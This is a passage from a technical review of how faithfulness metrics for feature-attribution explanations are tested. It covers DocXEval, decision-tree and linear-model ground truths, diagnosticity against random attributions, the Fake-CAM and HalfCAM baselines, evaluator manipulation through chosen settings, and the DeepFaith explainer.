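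### The document study and its outliers

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent replication. It uses eight datasets to apply 13 attribution methods to four models that classify scanned documents, label their contents or answer questions about them. The faithfulness metrics agreed much more than in the earlier image studies. Faithfulness correlation, its single-feature version, sufficiency and two scores based on deletion curves all correlated strongly with one another, and the pattern was similar across the three tasks.

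One possible reason is that Saifullah and colleagues grouped the input into words and image patches and compared all the methods at that level. This largely removes the differences between coarse and fine maps, which divided the metrics in LATEC. The grouping also suits occlusion, which removes whole groups at a time. Occlusion scored as the most faithful method overall in their study, though the metrics in LATEC gave conflicting results for it. Like occlusion, all five of the strongly correlated metrics replace parts of the input, so occlusion's high score may partly reflect the resemblance between method and metric that Klein and colleagues describe.

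Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any other faithfulness metric, and Saifullah and colleagues call both unreliable. Lack of correlation alone would be weak evidence for that. Their version of infidelity perturbs the input with noise, while the metrics that agree with each other substitute a baseline value, so infidelity could differ because it measures the response to a different kind of change. ROAD would also fail this test in LATEC, perhaps because it measures faithfulness correctly.

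Their second reason is that neither metric could reliably separate good attribution methods from bad ones in their statistical comparisons. Noisy scores would explain both that result and the missing correlations. Selbæk and Hammer add evidence that does not depend on agreement between metrics. They shuffled the values within an explanation, which destroys its account of how each feature affects the output, but infidelity scores did not reflect the damage. They used tabular data, so this supports the verdict on infidelity but does not confirm it for documents.

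### One correlation, several readings

Researchers draw different conclusions from a high correlation between metrics. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) introduces rank-based versions of existing metrics and tests them on 300 explanations of credit decisions. The new faithfulness metric correlates with a conventional one at 0.72 to 0.80, which the paper cites as evidence that the two capture the same concept. It may well be, but then the new metric also has any flaws of the old one.

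Stassin and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.9 between two metrics as a sign that one may be redundant. Selbæk and Hammer argue that a new metric that only reproduces an existing ranking adds nothing, and they count a high correlation between their own metric and an established one as a weakness of their work. Saifullah and colleagues say that correlating metrics can both increase confidence in an evaluation and reveal which metrics are redundant. A single correlation cannot do both, because if one metric is redundant given another, their agreement is no reason for extra confidence.

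Choosing between these readings requires some knowledge of which explanations are right. In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues tried to get this knowledge by generating images from rules, so that they would know the correct attributions. This was possible only with very simple models, and the results did not resemble those from the larger network, so they measured consistency instead.

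## Tests on models whose correct explanation is known

Tomsett and colleagues gave up on generating correct attributions, but other researchers have tested metrics against explanations whose quality they know in advance. Some use a model simple enough to read. A linear model's output is a sum of terms cᵢxᵢ, one for each feature, so those terms are a natural reference attribution. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, so anyone can list the features it tested along the way.

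Other researchers plant a feature in artificial data, such as a wave in random noise, and assume that a network which classifies the data accurately must be using that feature. An easier approach doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. An attribution made of random numbers is almost certainly bad, so a metric should score it lower than the output of a real attribution method.

To test whether agreement among metrics is good evidence that an explanation is correct, researchers need to know how often correct and incorrect explanations each pass every metric. Most published tests provide only part of this information.

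### Perfect explanations of a decision tree

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained a decision tree on 50,000 artificial images and tested four metrics on 2,000 more. Each image measures 128 by 128 pixels and shows circles, squares and crosses on a black background. The tree has to predict a number that depends on how many of each shape there are:

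- label = ½ sin(π/2 × circles) + ¼ sin(π/2 × squares) + ⅙ sin(π/2 × crosses)

Each test in the tree checks one pixel. To explain an output, the researchers marked the pixels that the tree had tested and weighted them using impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels are at a given point in the tree. They gave all other pixels a weight of zero. They reasoned that these explanations are perfect because they come from the tree itself, so any metric that scores them as less than perfect must be wrong.

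Faithfulness Correlation and its single-feature version, here called Faithfulness Estimate, are closely related. The other two metrics are infidelity and Region Perturbation, which replaces whole patches.

The researchers then trained a second tree on images with textured backgrounds. Blacking out part of these images is more likely to produce an out-of-distribution input than it is with black backgrounds, where the result could often have come from the dataset. The table gives the average scores.

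| Metric | Score taken as perfect | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

On the black background, Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate differed by about 0.01, but both were more than 0.2 below 1, the supposed perfect score. If 1 is the right standard, their close agreement did not mean they were accurate. A developer who required a score of 0.9 would have rejected a perfect explanation with an average score on either metric. However, these scores are averages over images, with standard deviations of about 0.3, so the two metrics may have disagreed on many individual images.

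On the textured background, the two metrics fell by different amounts and no longer agreed, which would have been a useful warning. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the poorer results to out-of-distribution inputs, which is plausible, but the second experiment also used a different tree with different explanations. They report that all four metrics got worse, although Region Perturbation rose slightly.

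### What a perfect score would be

The argument depends on whether a perfect explanation really should score 1, or 0 for infidelity. For Region Perturbation it should not. The metric is an average fall in the model's output:

- Region Perturbation = [ sum over steps k = 1 to L of ( f(x) − f(x after k replacements) ) ] / (L + 1)

An image with one circle and no other shapes has the label 0.5, and an empty image has the label 0. If the tree predicts both correctly, a first replacement that removed all trace of the circle would score only about 0.5. An image with three circles has the label −0.5, so removing them would raise the output and make the score negative. An average of 0.22 is therefore not 0.78 short of a perfect score. Region Perturbation disagrees with the two correlation metrics partly because its scores are in different units.

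Infidelity has a similar problem. The labels lie between −0.92 and 0.92, and a regression tree predicts averages of its training labels, so its output can change by at most 1.84, or about 3.4 when squared. Yet infidelity reached 481 on one image with a black background and 48 billion on one with a textured background. Almost all of each score must come from the other term in the formula, the change that the attribution predicts. Impurity weights aren't in the units of the output, and this mismatch raises infidelity however well the weights identify the pixels that the tree used.

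The two correlation metrics do have a maximum of 1. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), for example, describes Faithfulness Estimate as running from −1 to 1, with 1 meaning complete alignment with the model. But an explanation that lists exactly what a tree did need not reach it, as a small invented tree shows:

- If pixel a is bright, the tree tests b and returns 0.9 if b is bright and 0.5 if it is dark.
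- If a is dark, the tree tests c and returns 0.8 if c is bright and 0 if it is dark.

Suppose a and b are each bright in half of the training images and c in a tenth of them, independently. For an image with all three bright, the tree tests a and b and returns 0.9. Testing a reduces the variance of the labels by 0.096, and testing b then reduces it by 0.04, so the attributions are 0.096, 0.04 and 0. Darkening b lowers the output by 0.4, but darkening a lowers it by only 0.1, because the tree then tests c, which is also bright. The correlation between the attributions and the changes in output is about 0.15.

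All the inputs in this example are familiar, and the tree did test a and b. The score is low because the explanation shows which tests did most to sort the training data, whereas the metric measures what would change this output. Shanklin and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind between two definitions of faithfulness. Under the first, an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it. Under the second, it is faithful if removing the marked features lowers the model's score. The tree's explanations are perfect under the first definition only.

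Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics are too unreliable for real use. Their results show that the absolute scores are hard to interpret, since a developer who saw 0.79 or 0.22 could not tell from the score that the explanation was correct. The study doesn't show that the metrics rank explanations wrongly, because it scored no incorrect ones. A metric that gave every correct explanation 0.79 and every incorrect one less would still rank them correctly.

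### Linear models and shuffled explanations

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, did compare better and worse explanations. They used tabular data, including credit and income records, and compared three metrics:

- ABC, the area under the ablation curve, which perturbs features in order of importance and records how the model's performance falls
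- PGI, which adds noise to the k most important features and measures how far the output moves
- BND, or bottleneck distance, which perturbs nothing and scores an explanation method by how closely the overall shape of its explanations matches that of other methods' explanations

The most informative test used a logistic regression fitted to an artificial dataset with 24 features, with the terms cᵢxᵢ as the reference attributions. These attributions were then damaged by shuffling the explanations among some of the rows. The more rows were shuffled, the worse a metric's score should have been.

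Only ABC's scores fell steadily as more rows were shuffled. BND's scores hardly changed until three quarters of the rows had been shuffled, and PGI's did not fall steadily. If BND and PGI had both rated a half-shuffled set about as good as the original, a developer would have been wrong to trust their agreement.

PGI's result follows largely from its formula. The effect of noise on a linear model's output depends on the coefficients, not the feature values. Shuffling gives a row another row's values of xᵢ but doesn't change the coefficients, so the shuffled explanations select features with equally large coefficients on average. Shuffling should therefore leave PGI unchanged, apart from a small effect of converting the model's score to a probability.

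The reference attribution also depends on the question being asked. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) simulated data from a formula in which one feature, X₂, has an average value of 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. When X₂ is 2, its contribution is 2 compared with a baseline of zero, but zero compared with its average. They also found that plain gradients were poor at measuring how much each feature contributed to an output but, with linear effects, almost perfect at separating the features that mattered from those that didn't. A researcher could therefore judge gradients right or wrong on the same simulation, depending on which of these tasks they tested.

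Barr and colleagues point out a different weakness in BND. It uses agreement among explanation methods as a metric, so it favours the method that most resembles the others. If most of the candidates are poor, it will probably choose a poor one.

Barr and colleagues also applied all three metrics to 13 kinds of explanation (three attribution methods with four baselines each, plus a random explanation). In their published list of each metric's top three, ABC and PGI ranked the same explanations in the same order on all five datasets. The list includes no reference attributions, so it probably covers their neural networks, for which nobody knows the correct explanation. The agreement is striking because one of these metrics passed the shuffling test and the other failed it. Barr and colleagues report discrepancies between the two metrics elsewhere, which could come from lower in the rankings.

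PGI's rankings also depended on its settings. On a dataset of spam emails, the explanation it ranked highest changed twice as k increased. When Gaussian noise was used to perturb the features, PGI ranked random numbers above one version of Integrated Gradients. Perturbing the features in another way changed the order of the baselines.

### Random explanations as the wrong answer

For a large network, researchers usually have no reference attribution, but they can always generate a random one. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, based a test on this and introduced the term diagnosticity. The diagnosticity of a metric F is the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations u and v:

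- D(F) = P( F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v )

To estimate it, they paired attributions from methods such as LIME and Integrated Gradients with random numbers, and counted how often each metric rated the real attribution as more faithful. This assumes the real attribution is almost always more faithful. They proved that if the assumption fails with probability at most ε, the estimate is off by at most ε. They expected ε to be small but did not measure it.

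The experiment used two text classifiers, BERT and a smaller convolutional network, on film-review sentences (SST), longer film reviews (IMDB) and news articles (AG). Each combination of classifier and dataset had 8,000 pairs. The table gives averages over the three datasets, along with the number of times each metric has to run the model for one explanation.

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs |
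|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of attributions with outputs | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of words removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had the highest averages, and Chan and colleagues recommend both. Their lead over monotonicity is small, and monotonicity did best on three of the six combinations of dataset and classifier, so the recommendation is based largely on their needing less computation. The 8% and 10% in the last row are low because the metric returns only yes or no, so most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure. They don't mean that the metric scores noise higher.

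Zhao and Aletras later repeated the test with normalised versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency and found much lower average diagnosticities of 0.394 and 0.349. On the film-review sentences, comprehensiveness scored 0.409, compared with 0.754 for BERT in the earlier study. Normalising alone can't change which of two explanations of the same text scores higher, but these versions also set negative values to zero, which creates ties. Most of the attribution methods also differed from those in the earlier study. Zhao and Aletras suggest that real methods sometimes pick out the same uninformative words repeatedly, while a random selection covers more of the text. Their own modified metrics scored 0.529 and 0.462, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

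The earlier probability calculations gave each metric a fixed accuracy, but a metric that picks the better explanation three times in four in one study and less than half the time in another has no single accuracy to put into Bayes' theorem.

### Telling a good explanation from a plausible rival

Distinguishing an attribution from random numbers should be easy, because random numbers carry no information about the model and a metric can pass by detecting any connection between the attribution and the model's behaviour. A developer choosing between LIME and Integrated Gradients needs a metric that can make a harder distinction, since both methods produce attributions with such a connection.

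Suppose two metrics reward both faithfulness and concentration of the attributions on a few words. Explanation A gets 0.8 for faithfulness and 0 for concentration, explanation B gets 0.6 and 0.4, and random numbers get at most 0.1 in total. Both metrics always score A and B above the random numbers, so their diagnosticity is 100%. But they also agree in scoring B (1.0) above A (0.8), although A is more faithful.

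An example from Chan and colleagues shows that two metrics can pass the random test reasonably well and still disagree about which real method is best. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", sufficiency ranked word omission first of four methods and LIME last, while the fraction of words removed before the label changes ranked LIME first and word omission last. On this dataset and classifier, the two metrics scored real attributions above random ones 72% and 64% of the time, respectively.

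*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) compares attribution methods on several image classifiers and reports that existing perturbation metrics often struggle even with the easy test of separating valid methods from random maps. It supports its own metric partly with a user study, in which the metric's rankings matched people's preferences better, but that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Causal diagnosticity, a later adaptation for language-model explanations, replaces the random numbers with more realistic wrong answers.

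### How accurate metrics are when they agree

The most direct test of agreement would be to count how often two metrics are right when they agree. Chan and colleagues ran every metric on pairs with a presumed right answer, so they had the data for this count, but they report only each metric's overall accuracy. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Barr and colleagues, and Zhao and Aletras don't report the count either.

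The published figures do set limits on it. Ignoring ties, two metrics agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

- accuracy when they agree = P(both right) / [ P(both right) + P(both wrong) ]

On BERT, comprehensiveness was right 76.7% of the time and sufficiency 73.6%. The result depends on how far their errors overlap:

| Overlap between their errors | Both right | Both wrong | Accuracy when they agree |
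|---|---|---|---|
| They never err on the same pair | 50.3% | 0% | 100% |
| They err independently | 56.4% | 6.2% | 90% |
| Their errors overlap as much as possible | 73.6% | 23.3% | 76% |

In the last row, requiring the metrics to agree gives slightly lower accuracy than using comprehensiveness alone. All three rows are consistent with the published averages. Counting the pairs on which both metrics were wrong would show which row is closest to the truth.

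Even then, the answer would apply only to comparisons with random numbers. A more useful version of the experiment would have four steps:

1. For each input, take a reference explanation and several wrong ones that look realistic, such as the explanation of a differently trained model, or the reference with two important features swapped.
2. Record which explanation in each pair every metric prefers.
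3. Among the pairs on which the metrics agree, count how often they prefer the reference.
4. Compare this with the accuracy of the best single metric over all the pairs, and with the figure that independent errors would give.

Reporting results separately for each kind of wrong explanation would also show which mistakes the metrics share. The metrics could all be 90% accurate overall and still miss the same kind of wrong explanation every time.

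### Planted features in time series

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared a perturbation metric with planted features. They hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a sine wave, at a random position in a series of 150 noisy values. The two classes in each dataset differed only in how strong or how long the pattern was. They trained ResNet and InceptionTime networks on eight such datasets.

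They scored attributions in two ways. One score measures how well the highest attributions overlap with the planted pattern, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the other, the degradation score, they removed the most important points first, then in a separate run the least important first, and compared the network's confidence between the two runs. This score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. They computed it once with zeros in place of the removed points and once with random noise like that in the background.

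The two fills can be used to check whether metrics that agreed were right. The table gives average scores for gradient attributions on the dataset where one class has a weak sine wave and the other a strong one.

| Network | Score | Weak wave | Strong wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Overlap with the planted wave | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| ResNet | Degradation, noise fill | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| ResNet | Degradation, zero fill | 0.51 | 0.04 |
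| InceptionTime | Overlap with the planted wave | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| InceptionTime | Degradation, noise fill | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| InceptionTime | Degradation, zero fill | 0.37 | 0.45 |

On both networks, the two fills agree about which class has the better attributions. Their ranking is consistent with the planted wave on InceptionTime but not on ResNet, so agreement alone doesn't show whether a ranking is correct. The noise fill comes from the same distribution as the background, so a wholly unnatural fill value probably didn't cause the error on ResNet.

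On average across networks and attribution methods, explanations for the class with the stronger or longer pattern had better overlap scores on seven of the eight datasets but worse degradation scores on six of the eight. These averages compare explanations of different inputs, and confidence may be easier to reduce for one class than for the other. Baer and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation between the two scores separately for each series. The average correlation for each dataset and class ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so the degradation score was a poor guide to overlap here as well.

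The planted pattern may be the wrong reference. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes the criticism that a fixed ground truth does not depend on the model being explained. A network might recognise a long wave from its first two peaks, and an attribution that marked only those peaks would be faithful but overlap poorly with the whole wave. Baer and colleagues saw signs of this with sudden shifts in level, where the attributions seemed to focus on the points of change. High accuracy shows that a network found something useful in the planted region, but not that it used the whole region.

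Two recent projects supply parts of a better test. *xaitimesynth* (2026) is a software package that generates time series with planted features and records their locations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* constructs heatmaps that overlap with a known region by exactly 100, 85, 70 or 55%, to study how correctness affects people's understanding. These heatmaps could serve as the graded wrong explanations that the missing experiment needs, but someone would have to pair them with a trained model before perturbation metrics could score them.

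### From simple models to large networks

A linear model cannot test some of the ways in which metrics err together, because it has no interactions and responds to unfamiliar values in the same way as to familiar ones. If an evaluator replaces the features in a set S with baseline values bᵢ, the output changes by exactly the sum of cᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) over S. An attribution made of those terms therefore has a faithfulness correlation of exactly 1, and its k highest-ranked features have the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency of any k features. With a shared baseline, these metrics agree and are right by construction.

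A researcher who measured how often metrics are correct when they agree on a linear model or decision tree would get an encouraging figure, but it might not apply to a neural network. A linear model has no counterpart to the black squares that made ResNet-50 predict crossword puzzles. Decision trees do have interactions, but their outputs stay within the range of their training labels, so they cannot produce the kind of extreme response that misled all four metrics in the two-feature example. These differences may explain why the early results of Tomsett and colleagues did not carry over to their larger network.

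A metric's failure on simple models is more likely to recur on neural networks when the metric's formula causes it. PGI measures the effect of small amounts of noise, so it will reflect a feature's slope rather than its contribution in any network that is roughly linear near the input. The low scores for decision trees are less informative because they depend partly on impurity weights, which neural networks don't have.

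Researchers can run tests with random explanations on the network they want to explain, so the results don't have to transfer from another network. However, these tests are easier for a metric to pass. Tests with planted features also use a real network, and the candidate explanations can be serious ones, but researchers still have to show that the network uses the features they planted.

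## Explanations built or selected to score well on several metrics

Researchers can also test metrics without knowing the correct explanation. They build a plainly useless explanation and check which metrics give it a high score. If several do, those metrics share a weakness.

### Fake-CAM

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built such an explanation, called Fake-CAM, in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. Class activation mapping (CAM) methods combine the activation maps inside an image classifier into a heatmap, weighting each map by its importance to the predicted class. Fake-CAM ignores the class and sets every pixel of the heatmap to 1 except the top-left one, which it sets to 0. Like the edge detector described earlier, it would give the same explanation for any network.

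Evaluators often score CAM methods by multiplying the image by the heatmap, which darkens the regions with low values, and running the classifier on the result, x′. Two common metrics use this step:

- Average Drop = average of max(0, f(x) − f(x′)) / f(x), as a percentage, where lower is better
- Average Increase = percentage of images for which f(x′) is greater than f(x), where higher is better

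The table compares Fake-CAM with Score-CAM, the best of the real methods on both metrics for these two networks. The scores are percentages over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| Metric | Fake-CAM, VGG-16 | Score-CAM, VGG-16 | Fake-CAM, ResNet-50 | Score-CAM, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 0.15 | 26.13 | 0.38 | 8.61 |
| Average Increase (higher is better) | 45.51 | 24.75 | 47.54 | 46.00 |
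| Insertion area (higher is better) | 35.70 | 47.00 | 38.72 | 54.16 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 32.87 | 9.52 | 38.06 | 13.33 |

Fake-CAM scores best on the first two metrics because it leaves the image almost unchanged. Its Average Drop is close to zero because it hides nothing the classifier relies on. Its Average Increase is close to 50% because a trivial change to an image raises the classifier's confidence about as often as it lowers it, and the metric counts every rise equally, however small. Neither metric penalises an explanation for marking too much. The scores are accurate in the sense that keeping the whole image preserves the prediction, but this is true of every image and every classifier.

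Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beats the real methods on both Average Drop and Average Increase for all six networks they tested. Their results show this for Average Drop, but Score-CAM has the better Average Increase on ResNet-101 (47.93 to 43.98) and ResNeXt-101 (47.70 to 42.43). Fake-CAM scores poorly on Deletion for every network. Almost all its pixels have the same value, so the evaluator removes them in an arbitrary order and the classifier's score falls slowly.

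### The correction and its own fake

To correct the problem, Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score called ADCC:

- ADCC = 3 / [ 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop) ]

Complexity is the average value of the heatmap. Coherency is the correlation between the heatmap and the one the same method produces for the masked image. Fake-CAM gets a perfect coherency score because its heatmap never changes, so it does well on two of the three components. It does badly only on complexity, but ADCC is a harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any component is. Fake-CAM scores 0.01%, while Score-CAM scores 82% on VGG-16.

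Later researchers have partly accepted this correction. *JAFAR* (2025), which introduces a method for sharpening a network's internal feature maps, uses ADCC as a more comprehensive measure. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) repeats the warning about Fake-CAM and calls for better evaluation methods, but its three main measures are ADCC, a second deletion-style score and the confidence-increase metric that Fake-CAM had discredited.

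*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) showed that a slightly different fake also scores well on ADCC. This fake, HalfCAM, sets one pixel to 0, another to 1 and all the rest to 0.5, which dims the image evenly. Its complexity is about 0.5 and its coherency is 1, so if the classifier still recognises the dimmed image, ADCC is close to 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. The real methods in the 2021 study scored between 0.70 and 0.79 on every network except VGG-16.

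Domeniconi and colleagues replace Average Drop with ROAD, which depends on the order of the pixels, and call the result ARCC. ARCC gives low scores to HalfCAM and two other trivial maps. They also tested the metrics on images of coloured shapes against busy backgrounds that carry no information about the class. Across ten attribution methods, ARCC correlated best with how well the heatmaps matched the shapes, and Average Drop correlated worst. Many of the shapes are very small, and ARCC gives higher scores to small heatmaps, so some of its advantage may come from the choice of images.

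### High scores that may be deserved

A high-scoring explanation is harder to judge when it depends on the model. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHAPE, which covers random parts of an image and credits each pixel with the average change in the model's output when that pixel is hidden. On three networks, SHAPE beat Grad-CAM and its successor Grad-CAM++ on both insertion and deletion. On ResNet-101, for example, SHAPE had an insertion area of 0.844, compared with 0.687 for Grad-CAM, and a deletion area of 0.088, compared with 0.174.

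Most SHAPE maps are blotches that people cannot interpret, and Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that their good scores are misleading. This evidence shows that the maps are implausible to people, but they could still be faithful, since a network may well rely on scattered patches that mean nothing to a person. Chowdhury and colleagues themselves describe SHAPE as faithful to the model. SHAPE also resembles the deletion metric, since both hide pixels and record the change in output. Its scores could therefore reflect real faithfulness, the network responding to unfamiliar images in the same way in both procedures, or both.

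Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, avoided this ambiguity by raising the scores without changing the explanations. They placed a wrapper around a text classifier and trained it to tell whether an input was a whole document, a rationale alone or a document with its rationale removed. The wrapper returns the classifier's usual output for a whole document, full confidence in the predicted class for a rationale alone, and zero confidence in that class for a document with its rationale removed.

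On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's rationales from 0.09 to 0.73. Sufficiency, which Hsia and colleagues reverse so that higher is better, rose from 0.08 to 0.26. Together these are nearly the highest scores possible. Randomly chosen words scored higher with the wrapper than LIME's rationales did without it.

The wrapped classifier is technically a different model, and the metrics correctly measure how it responds to fragments. But its predictions on real documents are exactly the same as before, so the improvement in both metrics cannot mean that LIME now explains those predictions better. It reflects only the model's behaviour on fragments.

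### Choosing the settings

An evaluator can change the result without touching either the model or the explanations. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, studied a deletion metric with three choices that researchers routinely make:

- how many pixels to remove at each step (three options)
- whether to replace them with Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a blur
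- whether to normalise the attributions first

This gives 18 combinations, all drawn from common practice. They used the metric to compare Kernel SHAP, saliency (the size of the gradient at each pixel) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network. On handwritten digits, LRP ranked last with uniform noise and first with a blur.

They then searched for the settings that most favoured each method over the other two. The table shows the results for chest X-rays from the PneumoniaMNIST dataset, where lower scores are better.

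| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (typical settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method can come first, although saliency and Kernel SHAP differ by only 0.4 in the last two rows. The scores are not comparable across rows. They appear to be sums over all the removal steps, so removing more pixels at a time lowers every method's score.

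On ImageNet and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, saliency stayed first in all the published comparisons. This may understate how easily an evaluator could change the winner, because the search maximised a difference in raw scores rather than looking for settings that put a method first. When Wickstrøm and colleagues averaged each method's rank over all 18 combinations, saliency had the worst average on every dataset. If those averages are right, another method beat it in more than half of the combinations on both ImageNet and FashionMNIST.

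They propose this average, which they call Mean Resilience Rank, because it prevents an evaluator from reporting only the most favourable combination. As they acknowledge, it takes a lot of computation, and someone still has to decide which settings to include. It also can't correct an error that all the settings share, such as a classifier's odd response to heavily altered images.

The same freedom can produce agreement among metrics. Suppose a method is no better than two rivals, so each setting of each metric ranks it first with probability 1/3, independently. An evaluator runs three metrics and reports the most favourable setting for each. The probability that all three rank the method first is [1 − (2/3)ˢ]³, where s is the number of settings tried per metric:

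| Settings tried per metric | Probability of a unanimous win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 6 | 76% |
| 18 | 99.8% |

Real settings give related results, so these figures overstate how much the evaluator gains from trying more of them. But related results can also make it easier to get the metrics to agree, because one choice can change several metrics at once, as the zero baseline did in the two-feature model. A reader who sees only the three chosen settings cannot tell this agreement from agreement that arose without such selection.

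### Training an explainer on ten metrics

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, explicitly optimise for agreement by putting ten faithfulness metrics into a common notation and training a neural network to produce attributions that score well on all of them. Four of the metrics, including faithfulness correlation and a modified infidelity, use the attribution values. The other six, including insertion and deletion, use only their ranking.

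Guo and colleagues' central objective is essentially to maximise faithfulness correlation. They argue that an explanation method that achieved the highest possible correlation for every input and every collection of subsets would also be optimal on all ten metrics. They describe this result as a theoretical substitute for ground truth.

The argument depends on such a method existing, and for many models none does. In the three-word film review, removing "never" lowers the probability more than removing "once", so "never" needs the larger attribution. But removing "never" and "dull" together lowers it less than removing "once" and "dull" together, so "once" needs the larger attribution. No list of three numbers can satisfy both requirements. The same problem can arise whenever features interact.

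In practice, the explainer only approximates the objective. Training starts with explanations from existing methods (14 methods for images). Guo and colleagues remove near-duplicates, then discard any explanation that falls below a cutoff on any of the ten metrics. The explainer first learns to imitate the remaining explanations, and training then gradually shifts to the correlation objective.

DeepFaith was tested on 12 combinations of model and dataset, covering images, text and tables, and ranked against existing methods on each metric. It had the best average rank on all 12, though it tied with occlusion on the two news-classification tasks. Training with both stages also gave better scores than training with either stage alone.

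The ten metrics provide fewer than ten separate results. On retinal scans classified by DeiT, a vision transformer, the Region Perturbation and deletion scores sum to within 0.006 of 1 for all 15 methods, and the IROF score is always within 0.006 of the Region Perturbation score. The average rank therefore counts practically the same measurement three times.

Kernel SHAP came second to DeepFaith on this task, with an average rank of 4.2 against 3.4, but beat it on six of the ten metrics. According to the listed settings, Kernel SHAP used only ten samples per explanation, as in the LATEC benchmark. If it again had to estimate a value for every patch from so few samples, its high scores are a reason to doubt the metrics.

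### A definition or a test

On one reading, DeepFaith's scores measure success directly. This reading defines a good explanation as one whose attributions predict how the output changes when any set of features is removed. Optimising the scores is then no more suspect than training a classifier to be accurate. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, defend a general form of this view. They point out that any metric can define an explanation method, which returns whichever explanation scores highest. Researchers who trust a metric to measure quality should have a reason for not using that method.

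On the other reading, the metrics are fallible signs of something else, such as which features the model relies on when it processes ordinary inputs. Optimisation can raise scores in any way available, including by exploiting the model's response to unfamiliar inputs, so it makes unfaithful explanations more likely to pass and brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. The resulting explanation may still be faithful, but its scores on the metrics used in training are no longer an independent check.

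Some further tests would help to separate these readings:

- Score the explainer with metrics that played no part in the filtering or training and that work differently, such as ones that retrain the model.
- Train classifiers that have to use a planted feature, and check whether the explainer finds it.
- Train a second classifier that makes similar predictions from different features, and check whether an explainer trained on it gives different explanations.

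Guo and colleagues test the explainer on held-out inputs, which shows that it has not merely memorised its training examples. But they use the same ten metrics to filter the training explanations and judge the result, and they report no systematic test against known answers. They also show heatmaps focused on meaningful regions, which is evidence of plausibility. In one example that comes closer to a known answer, a model predicts people's age group from health data, and DeepFaith correctly gives age the largest attribution. If exact age was one of the model's inputs, though, almost any method should pass that test.

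Zhou and Shah tested an optimised explanation on metrics it had not been optimised for. For sentences from film reviews, they searched for the word ranking that maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. This ranking beat LIME on both, scoring 0.740 to LIME's 0.682 on comprehensiveness and 0.020 to 0.033 on sufficiency, where lower is better. Results on four other metrics were mixed. The optimised ranking needed the fewest deletions to change the predicted label, but LIME did better on whether deleting the top word alone changed the label and on the correlation between attributions and the effects of single-word deletions. On the fourth metric, random explanations scored highest, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in the metric.

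They also randomised the labels and planted words or sentences that revealed them, so an accurate classifier had to use the planted text. The table gives the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top. "One class" means they altered only examples with one of the two labels.

| Planted text | Optimised ranking | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single word, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
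| Sentence, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Sentence, one class | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Replaced words, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Replaced words, one class | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Optimisation did not ruin the explanations, which counts against the most pessimistic version of the second reading. But their consistent lead on the two target metrics did not carry over to the planted text. The optimised ranking was clearly better only when the planted sentence appeared in one class, and Zhou and Shah note that this setup matches the way comprehensiveness and sufficiency work. In that setup, deleting the sentence turns the input into a typical example of the other class.

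### Reporting only the favourable metrics

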